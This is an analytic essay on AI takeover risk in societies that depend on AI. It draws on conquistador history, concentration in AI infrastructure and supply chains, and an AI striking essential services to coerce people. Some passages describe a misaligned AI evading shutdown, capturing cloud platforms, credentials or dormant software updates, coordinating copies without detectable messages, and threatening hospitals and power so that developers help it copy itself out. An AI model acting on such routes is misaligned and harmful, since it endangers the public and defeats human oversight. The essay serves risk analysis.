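A simple calculation shows how this could help a weaker AI. Suppose officials suspect that an AI is preparing a takeover and can shut it down, along with everything that depends on it. Let *p* be the probability that their suspicion is correct, *L* the loss if they let a real takeover go ahead, and *D* the damage done by the shutdown. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is worth doing when

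*p* > *D* ÷ *L*.

In this invented example, both losses are measured in deaths and *L* is 10 million. In a society that can manage without AI, a shutdown might kill 1,000 people, so officials should order one if they think the chance that the danger is real is above 1 in 10,000. In a society that depends on AI for its food, medicine and heating, a shutdown might kill 2 million people, so officials should order one only if they think the chance is above 1 in 5.

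Even with the same off switch, an AI needs much less skill at deception to avoid being shut down in a society that depends heavily on AI than in one that doesn't. It can leave quite a lot of evidence behind in the dependent society, but has to avoid almost any suspicion in the other.

Real officials would not have such figures, and they would have other reasons to hesitate. A minister who orders a shutdown will be blamed for the deaths it causes, while nobody may ever find out whether the AI was dangerous. Officials might have gentler options, such as shutting the AI down in one region first, or for only a day. These reduce *D* but also warn the AI.

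If the shutdown works only with probability *s*, the condition becomes *p* > *D* ÷ (*s* × *L*). In the dependent society, an even chance of success would double how sure officials need to be of the danger, from 1 in 5 to 2 in 5. Below *s* = 0.2, the required probability would exceed 1, so attempting a shutdown would do more harm than good on average even if officials were certain of the danger. If a means of shutdown no longer exists, its *s* is zero. Officials who have never tested a shutdown may not know how far *s* has fallen.

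## Whether centralized societies are easier to conquer than distributed ones

A society's centre includes the officials who could order a shutdown and the control rooms and command networks that would carry it out. An attacker who captured this centre might not have to defeat the rest of society, which might keep following the centre's instructions. Dependence on AI could make societies more centralised if a few systems came to direct work that thousands of offices and firms used to organise themselves. The history of conquest gives some evidence of how much this would help an attacker.

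The hypothesis is that whoever captures the centre of a centralised society takes over a working government. Tax collectors and courts keep operating, and people obey the new ruler out of habit. An invader has to defeat a distributed society village by village, because no chief can surrender on behalf of the others. A historian writing in Washington State Magazine similarly argues that the peoples of Mexico and the Andes became more vulnerable to Spain by building dense, complex societies. Spanish governors replaced Aztec and Inca rulers and relied on native institutions to collect tribute and organise labour.

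Since the Renaissance, political writers have distinguished between taking a country and holding it. Centralisation may make a country harder to take but easier to hold. The Ottoman sultan, for example, governed through officials whom he appointed and moved as he liked, so an invader would find no discontented lord to let him in. But once the invader had beaten the sultan, nobody else could rally the population. The king of France shared power with nobles who had their own followers. Some nobles might welcome an invader, but others would go on resisting after he had won.

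### The Aztec and Inca empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recounts the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés there, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him.

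This stopped working within months. According to a Macmillan history textbook, Moctezuma's influence crumbled once he was a prisoner. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, Moctezuma died, and the invaders fled with heavy losses. The Aztecs chose a new ruler and fought on. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city that August.

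Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. He agreed to meet Pizarro because Pizarro promised peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. The rest of Atahualpa's troops in the area backed away, and for months Pizarro gave the empire orders through his captive. He then had Atahualpa killed, allied himself with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cusco, and installed Manco Inca as a puppet. Manco later escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cusco. The Spaniards did not secure the whole region until 1572.

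Peru fits the hypothesis better than Mexico does. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him after the Spanish captured him, while Moctezuma's stopped, and Cortés then had to destroy the capital to win. Holding the ruler was useful only as long as officials treated his orders as binding. Even in Peru, the Spanish needed forty years to complete the conquest after capturing Atahualpa in one afternoon.

### Peoples who held out

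The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture. They kept out the Incas, who tried to conquer the region in 1460 and 1491, according to Country Studies' *Precolumbian Civilizations*. Spain also failed in the long run, despite early victories. Disi Pavlic's *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* divides the war, which began in 1536, into two periods. In the first, the Mapuche fought as their religion and customs required, in huge formations and eye-catching dress, and were usually defeated. They lost 3,000 men in the battle of Andalién, and within months the Spaniards had put 20,000 people to work in gold mines.

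The Mapuche then began to ride horses, fight in small squadrons and ambush the Spaniards. When the Spaniards burned their crops, they planted small fields in remote mountain valleys, kept more cattle and replaced maize with wheat, which they could harvest sooner. In December 1598, about 150 warriors came across the Spanish governor asleep in an unguarded camp at Curalaba and killed him. Spain lost more than half of its settlements in Chile in the uprising that followed. The Mapuche remained independent until Chilean and Argentine armies conquered them in 1883.

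Disi Pavlic attributes the Mapuche's successful resistance to their switch to guerrilla war and to what military theorists call the identification problem, meaning that the Spaniards could not tell fighters from everyone else. He finds the usual explanation, that societies without a hierarchy are harder to conquer, insufficient because most tribal societies failed to hold off the Spaniards. The Spaniards also did not understand Mapuche society, and they killed and enslaved people indiscriminately, which turned almost all the Mapuche into enemies. Most of those who had cooperated with Spain deserted or died in the uprising. The Spaniards had married into the ruling families of Peru and Mexico (the governor who died at Curalaba was married to a niece of the last Inca emperor), but southern Chile had no such family to join.

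Spain's colony in Chile was also centralised, and it nearly collapsed after losing its governor at Curalaba. It survived because its real centre was on another continent. From 1600 the Spanish crown paid for an army there, at first with 82,500 pesos a year and from 1606 with 293,000, and it could always appoint another governor. Nobody outside Pizarro's reach could do the same for Atahualpa's empire.

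Other long wars are harder to interpret. The Chichimeca, a group of mobile peoples in northern Mexico, fought the Spaniards from 1550 to 1606 around the silver mines and the roads serving them. Lumen Learning's *Indigenous Efforts Against Colonialism* attributes much of the difficulty of defeating such peoples to the horses they acquired. The Maya of Yucatán lived in about sixteen independent states with no common capital. MyHistorian's *Spanish Conquest of Yucatán* gives this as the reason they resisted for nearly two decades after the first Spanish expedition in 1527.

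The Itza, another Maya people, held out until 1697, but they had a king and an island capital, so decentralisation cannot be the reason. The history blogger drbeachcombing (2016), in *The Itza*, thinks they were lucky because epidemics reached them without a Spanish army close behind, which gave them time to learn how dangerous the Spaniards were and how to avoid or defeat them. Some peoples may also have stayed independent because their land was poor and nobody tried very hard to take it.

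### Kokotajlo's argument and its critics

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI might not need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. People often assume it would, because an AI that starts out in a laboratory has very few resources. Cortés, Pizarro and their men were better armed than their enemies, but their enemies could still kill them and sometimes nearly wiped them out.

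His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes faced enemies with more cannons. Holding the ports was enough to control much of the trade, so he did not try to conquer the empires behind them. Each port was a *point of seizure*, a single system, supplier or site whose capture gives control over much that depends on it.

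Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain all this. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests in places such as the Canary Islands. They knew when they could get away with breaking a promise, and their opponents often misjudged them. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The attacker can begin with one small victory, gain allies from it and use them to win the next. An AI might do this with only a moderate lead over its opponents, perhaps by advising one human faction until it had become the faction's real ruler.

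He wrote the essay after reading little more than Wikipedia, and readers soon raised objections. The main one was disease. Native Americans had no resistance to smallpox and other European infections, and one critic argued that a civilisation that has lost 90% of its people has more or less ceased to exist. But the Washington State historian explains that the population took the first century and a half to fall that far, so most of the deaths came after the conquests. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had seized Moctezuma and found his first allies, and it killed people on both sides.

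In Peru, disease did more to decide the outcome. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa and his brother then went to war over the succession. That war had only just ended when Pizarro attacked the centralised empire. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped by causing chaos, but points out that it didn't help Afonso, whose opponents had long lived with the same infections. The Mapuche also give us reason to doubt that disease was decisive everywhere, since they won even though epidemics killed up to 80% of them.

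Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that tiny forces conquered empires. About 99% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 came from Mexico. Tlaxcala and other cities wanted to destroy the Aztecs for their own reasons, so the conquest was partly a revolt that left the Spaniards in charge. This makes Cortés's 500 men less impressive as soldiers, but it fits Kokotajlo's account of takeover as diplomacy, because leading one side in an existing conflict takes much less power than defeating both.

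Critics also suspected that he had picked his cases. He replied that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that he had predicted a third example before he found Afonso. But when someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he could think only of expeditions that had found little and starved. The failures against the Mapuche, the early failures in Yucatán, and Portugal's defeat in Morocco should also be counted. Portugal lost 8,000 soldiers and its king in a single battle there in 1578. The king had no children, and within three years the king of Spain had taken the Portuguese throne. Even Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to rival traders.

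Kokotajlo's cases refute the idea that an attacker must start out stronger than everyone else, but they don't show how often a small force with a modest advantage succeeds. They may also reveal more about the targets than he intended, since two of his three conquerors won by seizing an emperor and the third by seizing a set of ports.

### Which countries Europeans colonised

If centralisation made societies easy to conquer, countries with a long history of organised states should have fallen to Europe first. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) tests a similar prediction with data on 111 countries outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them between 1463 and 1937 and never colonised the other 19. For each country, the paper measures how long states had existed there before 1500, how long people had farmed, and which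 technologies they used in 1500, such as writing, steel and firearms.

*Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) finds that countries with longer state histories were less likely to become European colonies, and those that did generally became colonies later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if centralized societies were easier to conquer. The same pattern held for countries with older agriculture or better technology. Together, these three measures of early development account for roughly a quarter of the differences in whether and when Europeans colonised a country, and the paper reports that the results for early development hold up under further statistical checks. Distance from Europe and from the equator also made colonisation less likely, and malaria delayed it.

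The three measures overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from having a state. In an analysis that included all three, only the age of farming clearly predicted whether a country was colonised, and only technology clearly predicted when. The paper treats the Aztecs and Incas as exceptions that fit this pattern, since both had states but no steel. The measure of state history covers whether a state existed, how large it was and whether its rulers were local, not how centralised it was. The date of colonisation is also a poor guide to how hard the fighting was, because Europeans may have reached some places late for other reasons.

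Hariri (2012), in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, also studied 111 countries and similarly concluded that states resisted better. One reason he gives is that a single ruler can organise a common defence, whereas independent groups are tempted to leave the fighting to their neighbours. The other is that a single state has fewer internal quarrels for an invader to exploit. In New England, settlers fought the Pequots alongside the Narragansetts, and then fought the Narragansetts alongside the Mohegans. India had an old civilisation but no unified administration, and European trading companies used its divisions to establish themselves there. Japan, under one government, expelled the Europeans and kept nearly all of them out for two centuries.

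Hariri also found that when Europeans did colonise a country with a long state history, they were more likely to govern it through its existing institutions. This is the best-supported part of the hypothesis. A state seems to have made a country harder to conquer but easier to run afterwards, much as the old comparison between the Ottoman Empire and France would suggest.

Africa's colonisation suggests that distributed societies are not necessarily safe from conquest. *Africa as a Success Story* (Henn and Robinson, 2024) argues that African societies deliberately organised to stop anyone centralising power, and that their small political scale left them very vulnerable to European expansion. A later version of the paper estimates that the continent had about 45,000 independent polities in 1880, at most 2% of which were states. European powers took almost all of the continent within about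 thirty years. They had quinine against malaria and far better weapons than Cortés had, but they also set African polities against one another, as *In pre-colonial Africa, political decentralization was by design* (UChicago News) describes. Ethiopia, the oldest state in the region, defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and lost its independence only from 1936 to 1941.

Whether division protects a society depends largely on whether the attacker grows stronger with each victory. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an attacker must defeat ten towns, has an 80% chance of beating each one, and must stop after a single defeat. If the fights don't affect one another, the attacker has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of taking all ten. But if each captured town supplies soldiers, so that the chance of winning rises to 85%, 90% and 95% in the next three fights and 100% after that, the attacker has about a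 58% chance of taking all ten. A single state with the soldiers of all ten towns might have defeated the attacker in the first battle.

### Applying this to a society run through AI

Obedience to whoever controls the centre would probably carry over to a society that depends on AI, and automation could make it more reliable. People in Tenochtitlan knew that their emperor was a prisoner, and they eventually stopped listening to him. Robots that obey every order from headquarters would not stop, so an AI that seized their command system might get the kind of obedience Pizarro had for a few months, without the risk that its subordinates would change their minds. The number of such systems and who controls them depend on how concentrated computing infrastructure is.

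An AI in this position would also have less trouble using what it captured than the Spaniards did. They did not at first speak the local languages and had to work through native elites, whom they took generations to replace with direct rule. In a dependent society, AI would already be doing much of the administration.

An AI could also benefit from rivalries among humans, as colonial conquerors did. A government at war, or a company about to lose a market, might accept help from an AI it had reason to distrust, as Tlaxcala accepted help from Cortés. The AI would only need to be useful enough to one side, rather than stronger than all of humanity. Rivalry can also protect people, particularly if it sets AI systems against one another. Colonial history includes examples of both effects. Mapuche groups formed military alliances among themselves, while many of their neighbours fought for Spain.

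Disease has no close equivalent in an AI takeover. Smallpox killed the Spaniards' opponents and mostly spared the Spaniards, without anyone planning it. An AI could try to cause a pandemic, but it would have to do so deliberately.

No Aztec army could sail to Spain to attack the conquistadors' home base, but people fighting an AI could reach the data centres it runs on. They would also be more familiar with the AI than the Aztecs were with the Spaniards. Developers can test an AI for years before it has any chance to attack, and earlier failures may teach people what to look for, as contact with the Spaniards taught the Itza. However, an AI may already work inside the institutions it would try to take over, whereas Cortés had to talk his way into the Aztec palace.

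The Mapuche example is the least encouraging for a society that depends on AI. The Mapuche could fight a long guerrilla war because they produced their own food, and having no capital would have helped them much less if their food had come from Spanish warehouses. They also relied on the Spaniards' inability to tell who was fighting. An AI that ran a country's phones, payments and cameras would have far more information about its opponents than any Spanish governor had, and people would have given it most of that information before the conflict began.

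## Where control of AI infrastructure is concentrated

AI services depend on a small number of suppliers and sites. If a misaligned AI captured one of these, it might not have to break into thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries separately. Pizarro and Afonso similarly gained influence over far more than they could have conquered piece by piece, Pizarro by capturing an emperor and Afonso by capturing ports.

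An attacker who controls a supplier can sometimes only stop its service, as blowing up a power station stops the electricity. In other cases the attacker can direct the service, for instance by sending instructions that customers' machines carry out. An AI that wants to rule needs the second kind of control, so capturing a supplier that everyone depends on would not necessarily help it.

### Chips and data centres

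The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's and Google's AI chips. It had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that Samsung and China's SMIC came next, with 5.9% and 5.4%. These figures cover chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is probably higher.

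Chip design is a little less concentrated. Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and roughly three quarters of that comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other big cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia.

An AI that controlled TSMC's factories could decide who got new chips, but it could not send commands to chips already in use. It might try to hide a flaw in new chips, but customers' engineers could find it, and the altered chips would take months to reach data centres in large numbers.

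Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their data centres are spread across many sites. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three physically separate zones. Someone who controlled one data centre could switch it off and perhaps copy or alter what ran there, but would not gain control of the others.

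When attacks during the war on Iran damaged several Amazon data centers at once, the outages affected banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reports. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in early March 2026, and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

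The zones in a region are supposed to back each other up if one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes defeated the standard backup plans by disabling two of the UAE's three zones at once. Tom's Hardware reports another strike on Bahrain a few weeks later and an attack in early April that disabled several zones.

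In September AWS announced that it could not restart several damaged sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). Customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain, or in one particular UAE zone, could not recover it. AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date for full service. Rebuilding data centres can be slow partly because they need large transformers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that delivery times for these have grown from under a year to more than four years, and that only two US factories can make the size that the most important military data centres require.

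AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions without waiting for the repairs, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Legal requirements delayed some customers. For example, an insurance platform needed regulators' approval to move because UAE rules require insurance data to stay in the country (Jabbour, *When data centres become targets*).

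The strikes stopped services without giving Iran control over them. They also suggest that destroying a region's data centres may not get rid of an AI that runs there. A bank that keeps a copy of its systems elsewhere can restart in another country. An AI with a copy elsewhere could do the same, and it would not wait for a regulator's permission.

### Cloud platforms and frontier models

Cloud companies rent out computers along with the software for managing them. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of the $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. AWS had lost three percentage points in a year, and SpaceX and Anthropic had entered the top ten for the first time. Armed forces use some of the same suppliers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, two of the Pentagon's main computing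 and command programmes run on the same commercial servers and power supplies as industry.

A cloud platform's management software can start, stop, copy and reconfigure customers' machines. An AI that controlled this software could do much more than one that controlled a single data center. It could give itself computing power, cut customers off or tamper with their servers. It would have more trouble with customers who encrypt their data with keys the cloud company does not hold. It also could not directly operate equipment controlled by a customer's own computers, as in many power stations.

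Few companies develop the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five of the leading ones were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
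| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The developers in the table share some of their infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents computing power to its competitors Anthropic and Google. An attacker inside one cloud company might therefore reach the models of several developers.

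Anyone who can alter a model on its developer's servers can change how it behaves for every customer who uses it there. This gives them real power, but only over the actions that customers let the model take. For example, a model that can only draft letters for a ministry cannot pay out the ministry's budget.

Customers can also switch to another model. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a customer would lose little capability by switching to one. But a bank that has built its procedures around one model might need months to switch, and a takeover attempt might last days. Epoch AI also thinks the top developers could have a much larger share of computing power within a few years.

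### Software updates

Many organisations let suppliers update their software automatically, so new instructions arrive on their machines without anyone there reading them. On 19 July 2024, an automatic update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks on its customers' machines, crashed computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new update file that required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information when Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have accessed. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's tests missed the error because they let the 21st item match anything, as earlier update files had.

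CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, airlines had delays and hospitals cancelled appointments. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were working again after ten days.

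One supplier's mistake thus reached critical services in many countries in little more than an hour. However, the mistake could only stop those services. According to CrowdStrike, it did not let anyone write arbitrary data to memory, which an intruder would need to do to take over a machine.

An AI that controlled Falcon's full software releases could do far more, but it would also face more obstacles. CrowdStrike tested those releases on its own computers and then on a few early customers, and the rest could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file that failed went to everyone at once, without these protections. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files gradually too. Gradual release catches an update that causes problems immediately, but a capable attacker could write one that did nothing until every customer had it.

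### Credentials

An AI agent needs credentials to read a company's files, pay its suppliers or unlock its doors. These are the passwords, keys and temporary codes that show a computer system who is making a request. An AI that controlled the service issuing them might be able to pose as any of that service's users. Other machines, and often people, would then treat its orders as coming from those users. It could still do only what each account is allowed to do, and some systems require a second person to approve large payments or dangerous actions.

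An AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 showed how many users can depend on one place to check their credentials. It began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to an automated program that runs in several copies and keeps DynamoDB's internet addresses up to date. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old lists at that moment and deleted the one now in use. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automation could not repair the damage.

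Engineers restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's servers had built up more work than it could get through. Nobody had a procedure for this, so engineers had to experiment before they found that restarting parts of it helped. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other sites and apps went down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

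Some customers outside Northern Virginia could not sign in to manage their AWS accounts. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not use one common kind of credential anywhere in the world, because Redshift sent a request to Northern Virginia to check it. AWS calls this a defect. Its regions are meant to be independent, but this hidden link meant that a failure in one could affect all of them.

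The outage locked people out but didn't let anyone else in, so it is evidence about dependence on a credential service, not about how easy one would be to capture. Servers already running in Northern Virginia kept running, so an AI on them could have continued working, although it would have had trouble starting new ones. Engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers could not file requests for help. People trying to shut down an AI might also find that their controls depend on the system they want to switch off.

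### A captured supplier or a shared model

A misaligned AI could gain power over many institutions by capturing a supplier they all use. It would have to break in or deceive the supplier's staff, then avoid discovery long enough to use its access. Large suppliers usually have better security than their customers. AWS is presumably harder to break into than a typical hospital, though easier than a thousand hospitals one by one. An AI that could break into a hospital but not AWS would gain nothing from the hospitals' shared dependence on AWS. Concentration of suppliers therefore lowers the capability needed for takeover only if capturing the supplier is easier than the AI's best alternative route to takeover.

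The institutions might instead already be running the same misaligned model, in which case it would not need to break in. Each bank and ministry would have installed the model, given it credentials and taught staff to rely on it. Security software that looks for intruders may not flag the model, because its access is authorized.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a version of this concern that doesn't require hostile intent. If organisations in finance or healthcare rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many of them at once. The paper also notes that developers adapt most advanced language systems from a small set of base models, so even products from different companies may share a flaw. Organisations that buy AI separately could therefore unintentionally create a point from which many of them could be taken over.

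It is less clear that the copies would act together. But they have the same trained tendencies, so a single event, such as the outbreak of a war, might prompt many of them to defect. A copy could also guess what the others would do by considering what it would do in their place, without sending a message that people could intercept.

Copies of an AI model might not cooperate, because each has its own instructions, records and task. A copy that schedules operations at a hospital might cheat to get its schedule approved, but that would give it no reason to help a copy at a bank. The two might also compete for the same servers. Copies are most likely to cooperate if they share a goal about the state of the world, rather than each wanting to succeed at its own job. This is why Carlsmith treats copies as a single agent only when they want the same outcomes.

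Copies may also misbehave only some of the time. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs of AISI's cybersecurity exercise. As an illustration only, if a model ran in 1,000 institutions and each copy had the same chance of defecting in a crisis, about 80 institutions would have a defecting AI. That could cause serious damage, but it would also alert the others to a fault in the model they were using.

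Shared flaws do make such warnings more informative. Choi and colleagues model two firms that must decide when to release AI products that may be unsafe. If the products are very similar, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe from its rival's early release. Similarity also makes the firms more likely to race to release too early. An early release wins customers from a rival only if the rival's product is also safe, and similar products are more often both safe.

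In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent any further harm. Dependence makes that assumption less realistic. A hospital that cannot function without its AI may keep using it after learning that the same AI model has defected elsewhere.

### Easy to seize, easy to shut down

Concentration also helps people who want to control AI. Inspectors could find most of the world's AI chips by visiting the data centres of five companies. A cloud company can cut off a developer that rents from it, and a developer can withdraw a model from everyone who uses it through the developer's servers. After the October 2025 outage, AWS turned off the faulty automation in all its regions. If there were thousands of small suppliers and models ran on private machines, a government would have no single company it could ask to take equivalent action.

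Spreading AI infrastructure across many sites makes it harder for an AI to seize and harder for people to shut down. In an example of this trade-off with invented figures, an AI has a 20% chance of seizing any one site and needs more than half of all sites to take over. People have a 90% chance of shutting down any one site, but they must shut down every site where the AI is running.

| Arrangement | AI seizes more than half | People shut down every site, if the AI runs at all of them |
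|---|---|---|
| One site | 20% | 90% |
| Ten sites with separate weaknesses | 0.6% | 35% |
| Ten sites with the same weakness | 20% | 35% |

If the ten sites have separate weaknesses, the AI is very unlikely to succeed at the six or more it needs. People have to succeed at all ten, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the sites share a weakness, whatever works at one works at all, so the AI's chance rises back to 20% while people's chance stays low.

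Many owners running one model is therefore the worst arrangement in the table. This could happen if thousands of institutions downloaded the same open-weight model and ran it on their own machines, where its developer could not withdraw it. A few sites running many different models would be better, since no single model would be everywhere and people would know where to go to switch one off. Today's large cloud platforms partly fit this description because they host models from competing developers, but an AI that captured the platform itself could still reach all of them.

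Whether concentration helps people or an attacking AI more depends partly on whether control of the concentrated layer lets someone direct AI systems or only stop them. People defending themselves often only need to stop an AI, while the AI has to get things done. Concentrated ownership of chips and buildings is therefore probably more useful to people, as long as they still control the sites. Concentration in models, updates and credentials is more useful to the AI, because it could give orders through them.

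An AI that needs large amounts of the most advanced hardware could run in few other places if its data centre closed. A smaller model might run on machines that no large company owns, and inspecting the big data centres would do little to find it. Concentrated control of infrastructure may therefore be less effective at containing the weaker AI systems that could become dangerous in a dependent society than more powerful ones.

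A central off switch is also of little use to people if AI administers the cloud platform and checks the engineers' credentials, because the AI may take control of the switch before the engineers can use it.

Finally, concentration makes a shutdown more disruptive. If essential services all run through one company, officials cannot switch off one part and keep the rest, as they could if the services were dispersed. So as dependence grows, concentration becomes less useful to people even if the number of suppliers stays the same, and an attacker who captures a supplier controls more of what people need.

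## Coercion by withholding automated services

An AI that runs an essential service might gain concessions without attacking anyone, by refusing to work until people meet its demands. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could show that an advanced AI is safe, calls this a strike. In its example, AI systems that have become part of hospitals, power grids and food supply privately threaten to bring these services down unless their developers help them copy themselves to outside computers. The developers then risk a catastrophe whether they agree or refuse.

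*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines coercion as limiting someone's choices by force or by threatening to make them worse off if they choose anything else. Threatening to withhold resources that a person depends on is therefore coercion. Companies that control access to essential online services already have some of this power, because they can make users hand over personal data or lose access.

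The pressure an AI could exert would depend on which service it ran.

| Service | What people lose if the AI stops | What they might use instead | What stopping costs the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Shops, employers and governments cannot send or receive money. | Cash, paper records and older software | It cannot pay its own suppliers or helpers. |
| Logistics | Food, fuel and spare parts stop moving. | Dispatchers who can plan deliveries by hand | Its data centres run short of parts and fuel. |
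| Power | Heating, water pumps and phones fail. | Crews who can switch equipment by hand | Its servers stop unless they have their own supply. |
| Medicine | Hospitals delay treatment and run out of drugs. | Doctors and pharmacists who still know the work | Very little directly, but deaths would turn people against it. |

An AI needs almost no skill to stop working. Even one far too weak to defeat an army could leave a million deliveries unplanned. The AI would find it much harder to keep people from replacing it before they feel they have to give in.

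### When giving in costs less than refusing

Let *d* be the loss a stoppage causes each day, *t* the number of days until people can replace the AI, and *k* the cost of the concession. If people care only about these costs, they should give in when

*d* × *t* > *k*.

In a hypothetical example, a stoppage would cost people $10 billion a day, and the AI demands something that would cost them $500 billion. Refusing is cheaper than giving in if they can replace the AI in less than 50 days. Refusing would cost $50 billion if replacement took 5 days and $2 trillion if it took 200.

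The AI, its demand and the daily damage are the same in both cases. Only the replacement time differs, and deskilling could increase it from 5 days to 200.

Replacing part of the service can be enough to let people refuse. If they could keep four fifths of it running by hand, the daily loss would fall to $2 billion, and the total over 200 days would be $400 billion, less than the concession. Losses would also shrink as people restored services. If the daily loss fell steadily from $10 billion to zero over the 200 days, the total would be $1 trillion instead of $2 trillion, and the break-even point would move to 100 days.

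Money is a poor measure of some losses, however. A country with food for 30 days cannot wait 200 days for deliveries to resume, however large the concession demanded. It would have to give in, find food some other way or let people starve.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI services will become harder to replace as AI spreads. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more of it to keep up, and eventually they cannot remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. A government could estimate how long it would take to replace each essential service, but it would have to run a trial to check the estimate.

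The people who decide may also not be the ones who suffer the consequences. In the *Safety Cases* example, the AI privately threatens its developers. Helping it escape might do them little immediate harm, while refusing could ruin the company. Most of the danger from an escaped AI would fall on everyone else. An AI would benefit from making demands like this one, where the person who has to agree bears only a small part of *k*.

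### Trust, further demands and rival systems

People who give in cannot be sure that the AI will go back to work. If it does so with probability *q*, giving in is worthwhile only when

*q* × *d* × *t* > *k*.

In the 200-day case, *q* has to be above 0.25. An AI that has just shut down hospitals might struggle to convince people it is even that trustworthy. It could reduce the risk by restoring one region at a time in return for part of what it wants. People could also demand the service back first, but then the AI would have to trust them.

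Giving in may also invite further demands. Four demands of $500 billion each would cost as much as refusing once and enduring the full 200 days. People who expected a fifth demand would do better to refuse the first, unless they could use the time they gained to prepare. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* similarly argues that allied governments yield to economic pressure more readily than enemies do, because they expect fewer future conflicts and worry less about looking weak. People might therefore give in more readily to an AI that had always seemed helpful and asked for one small thing than to an openly hostile one.

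If another company's AI could take over the work in two days, *t* would be two days, however much people had forgotten about how to do it. The rival AI would need the right data and access, and it would have to be willing to help. If it were built on the same model, it might stop working too.

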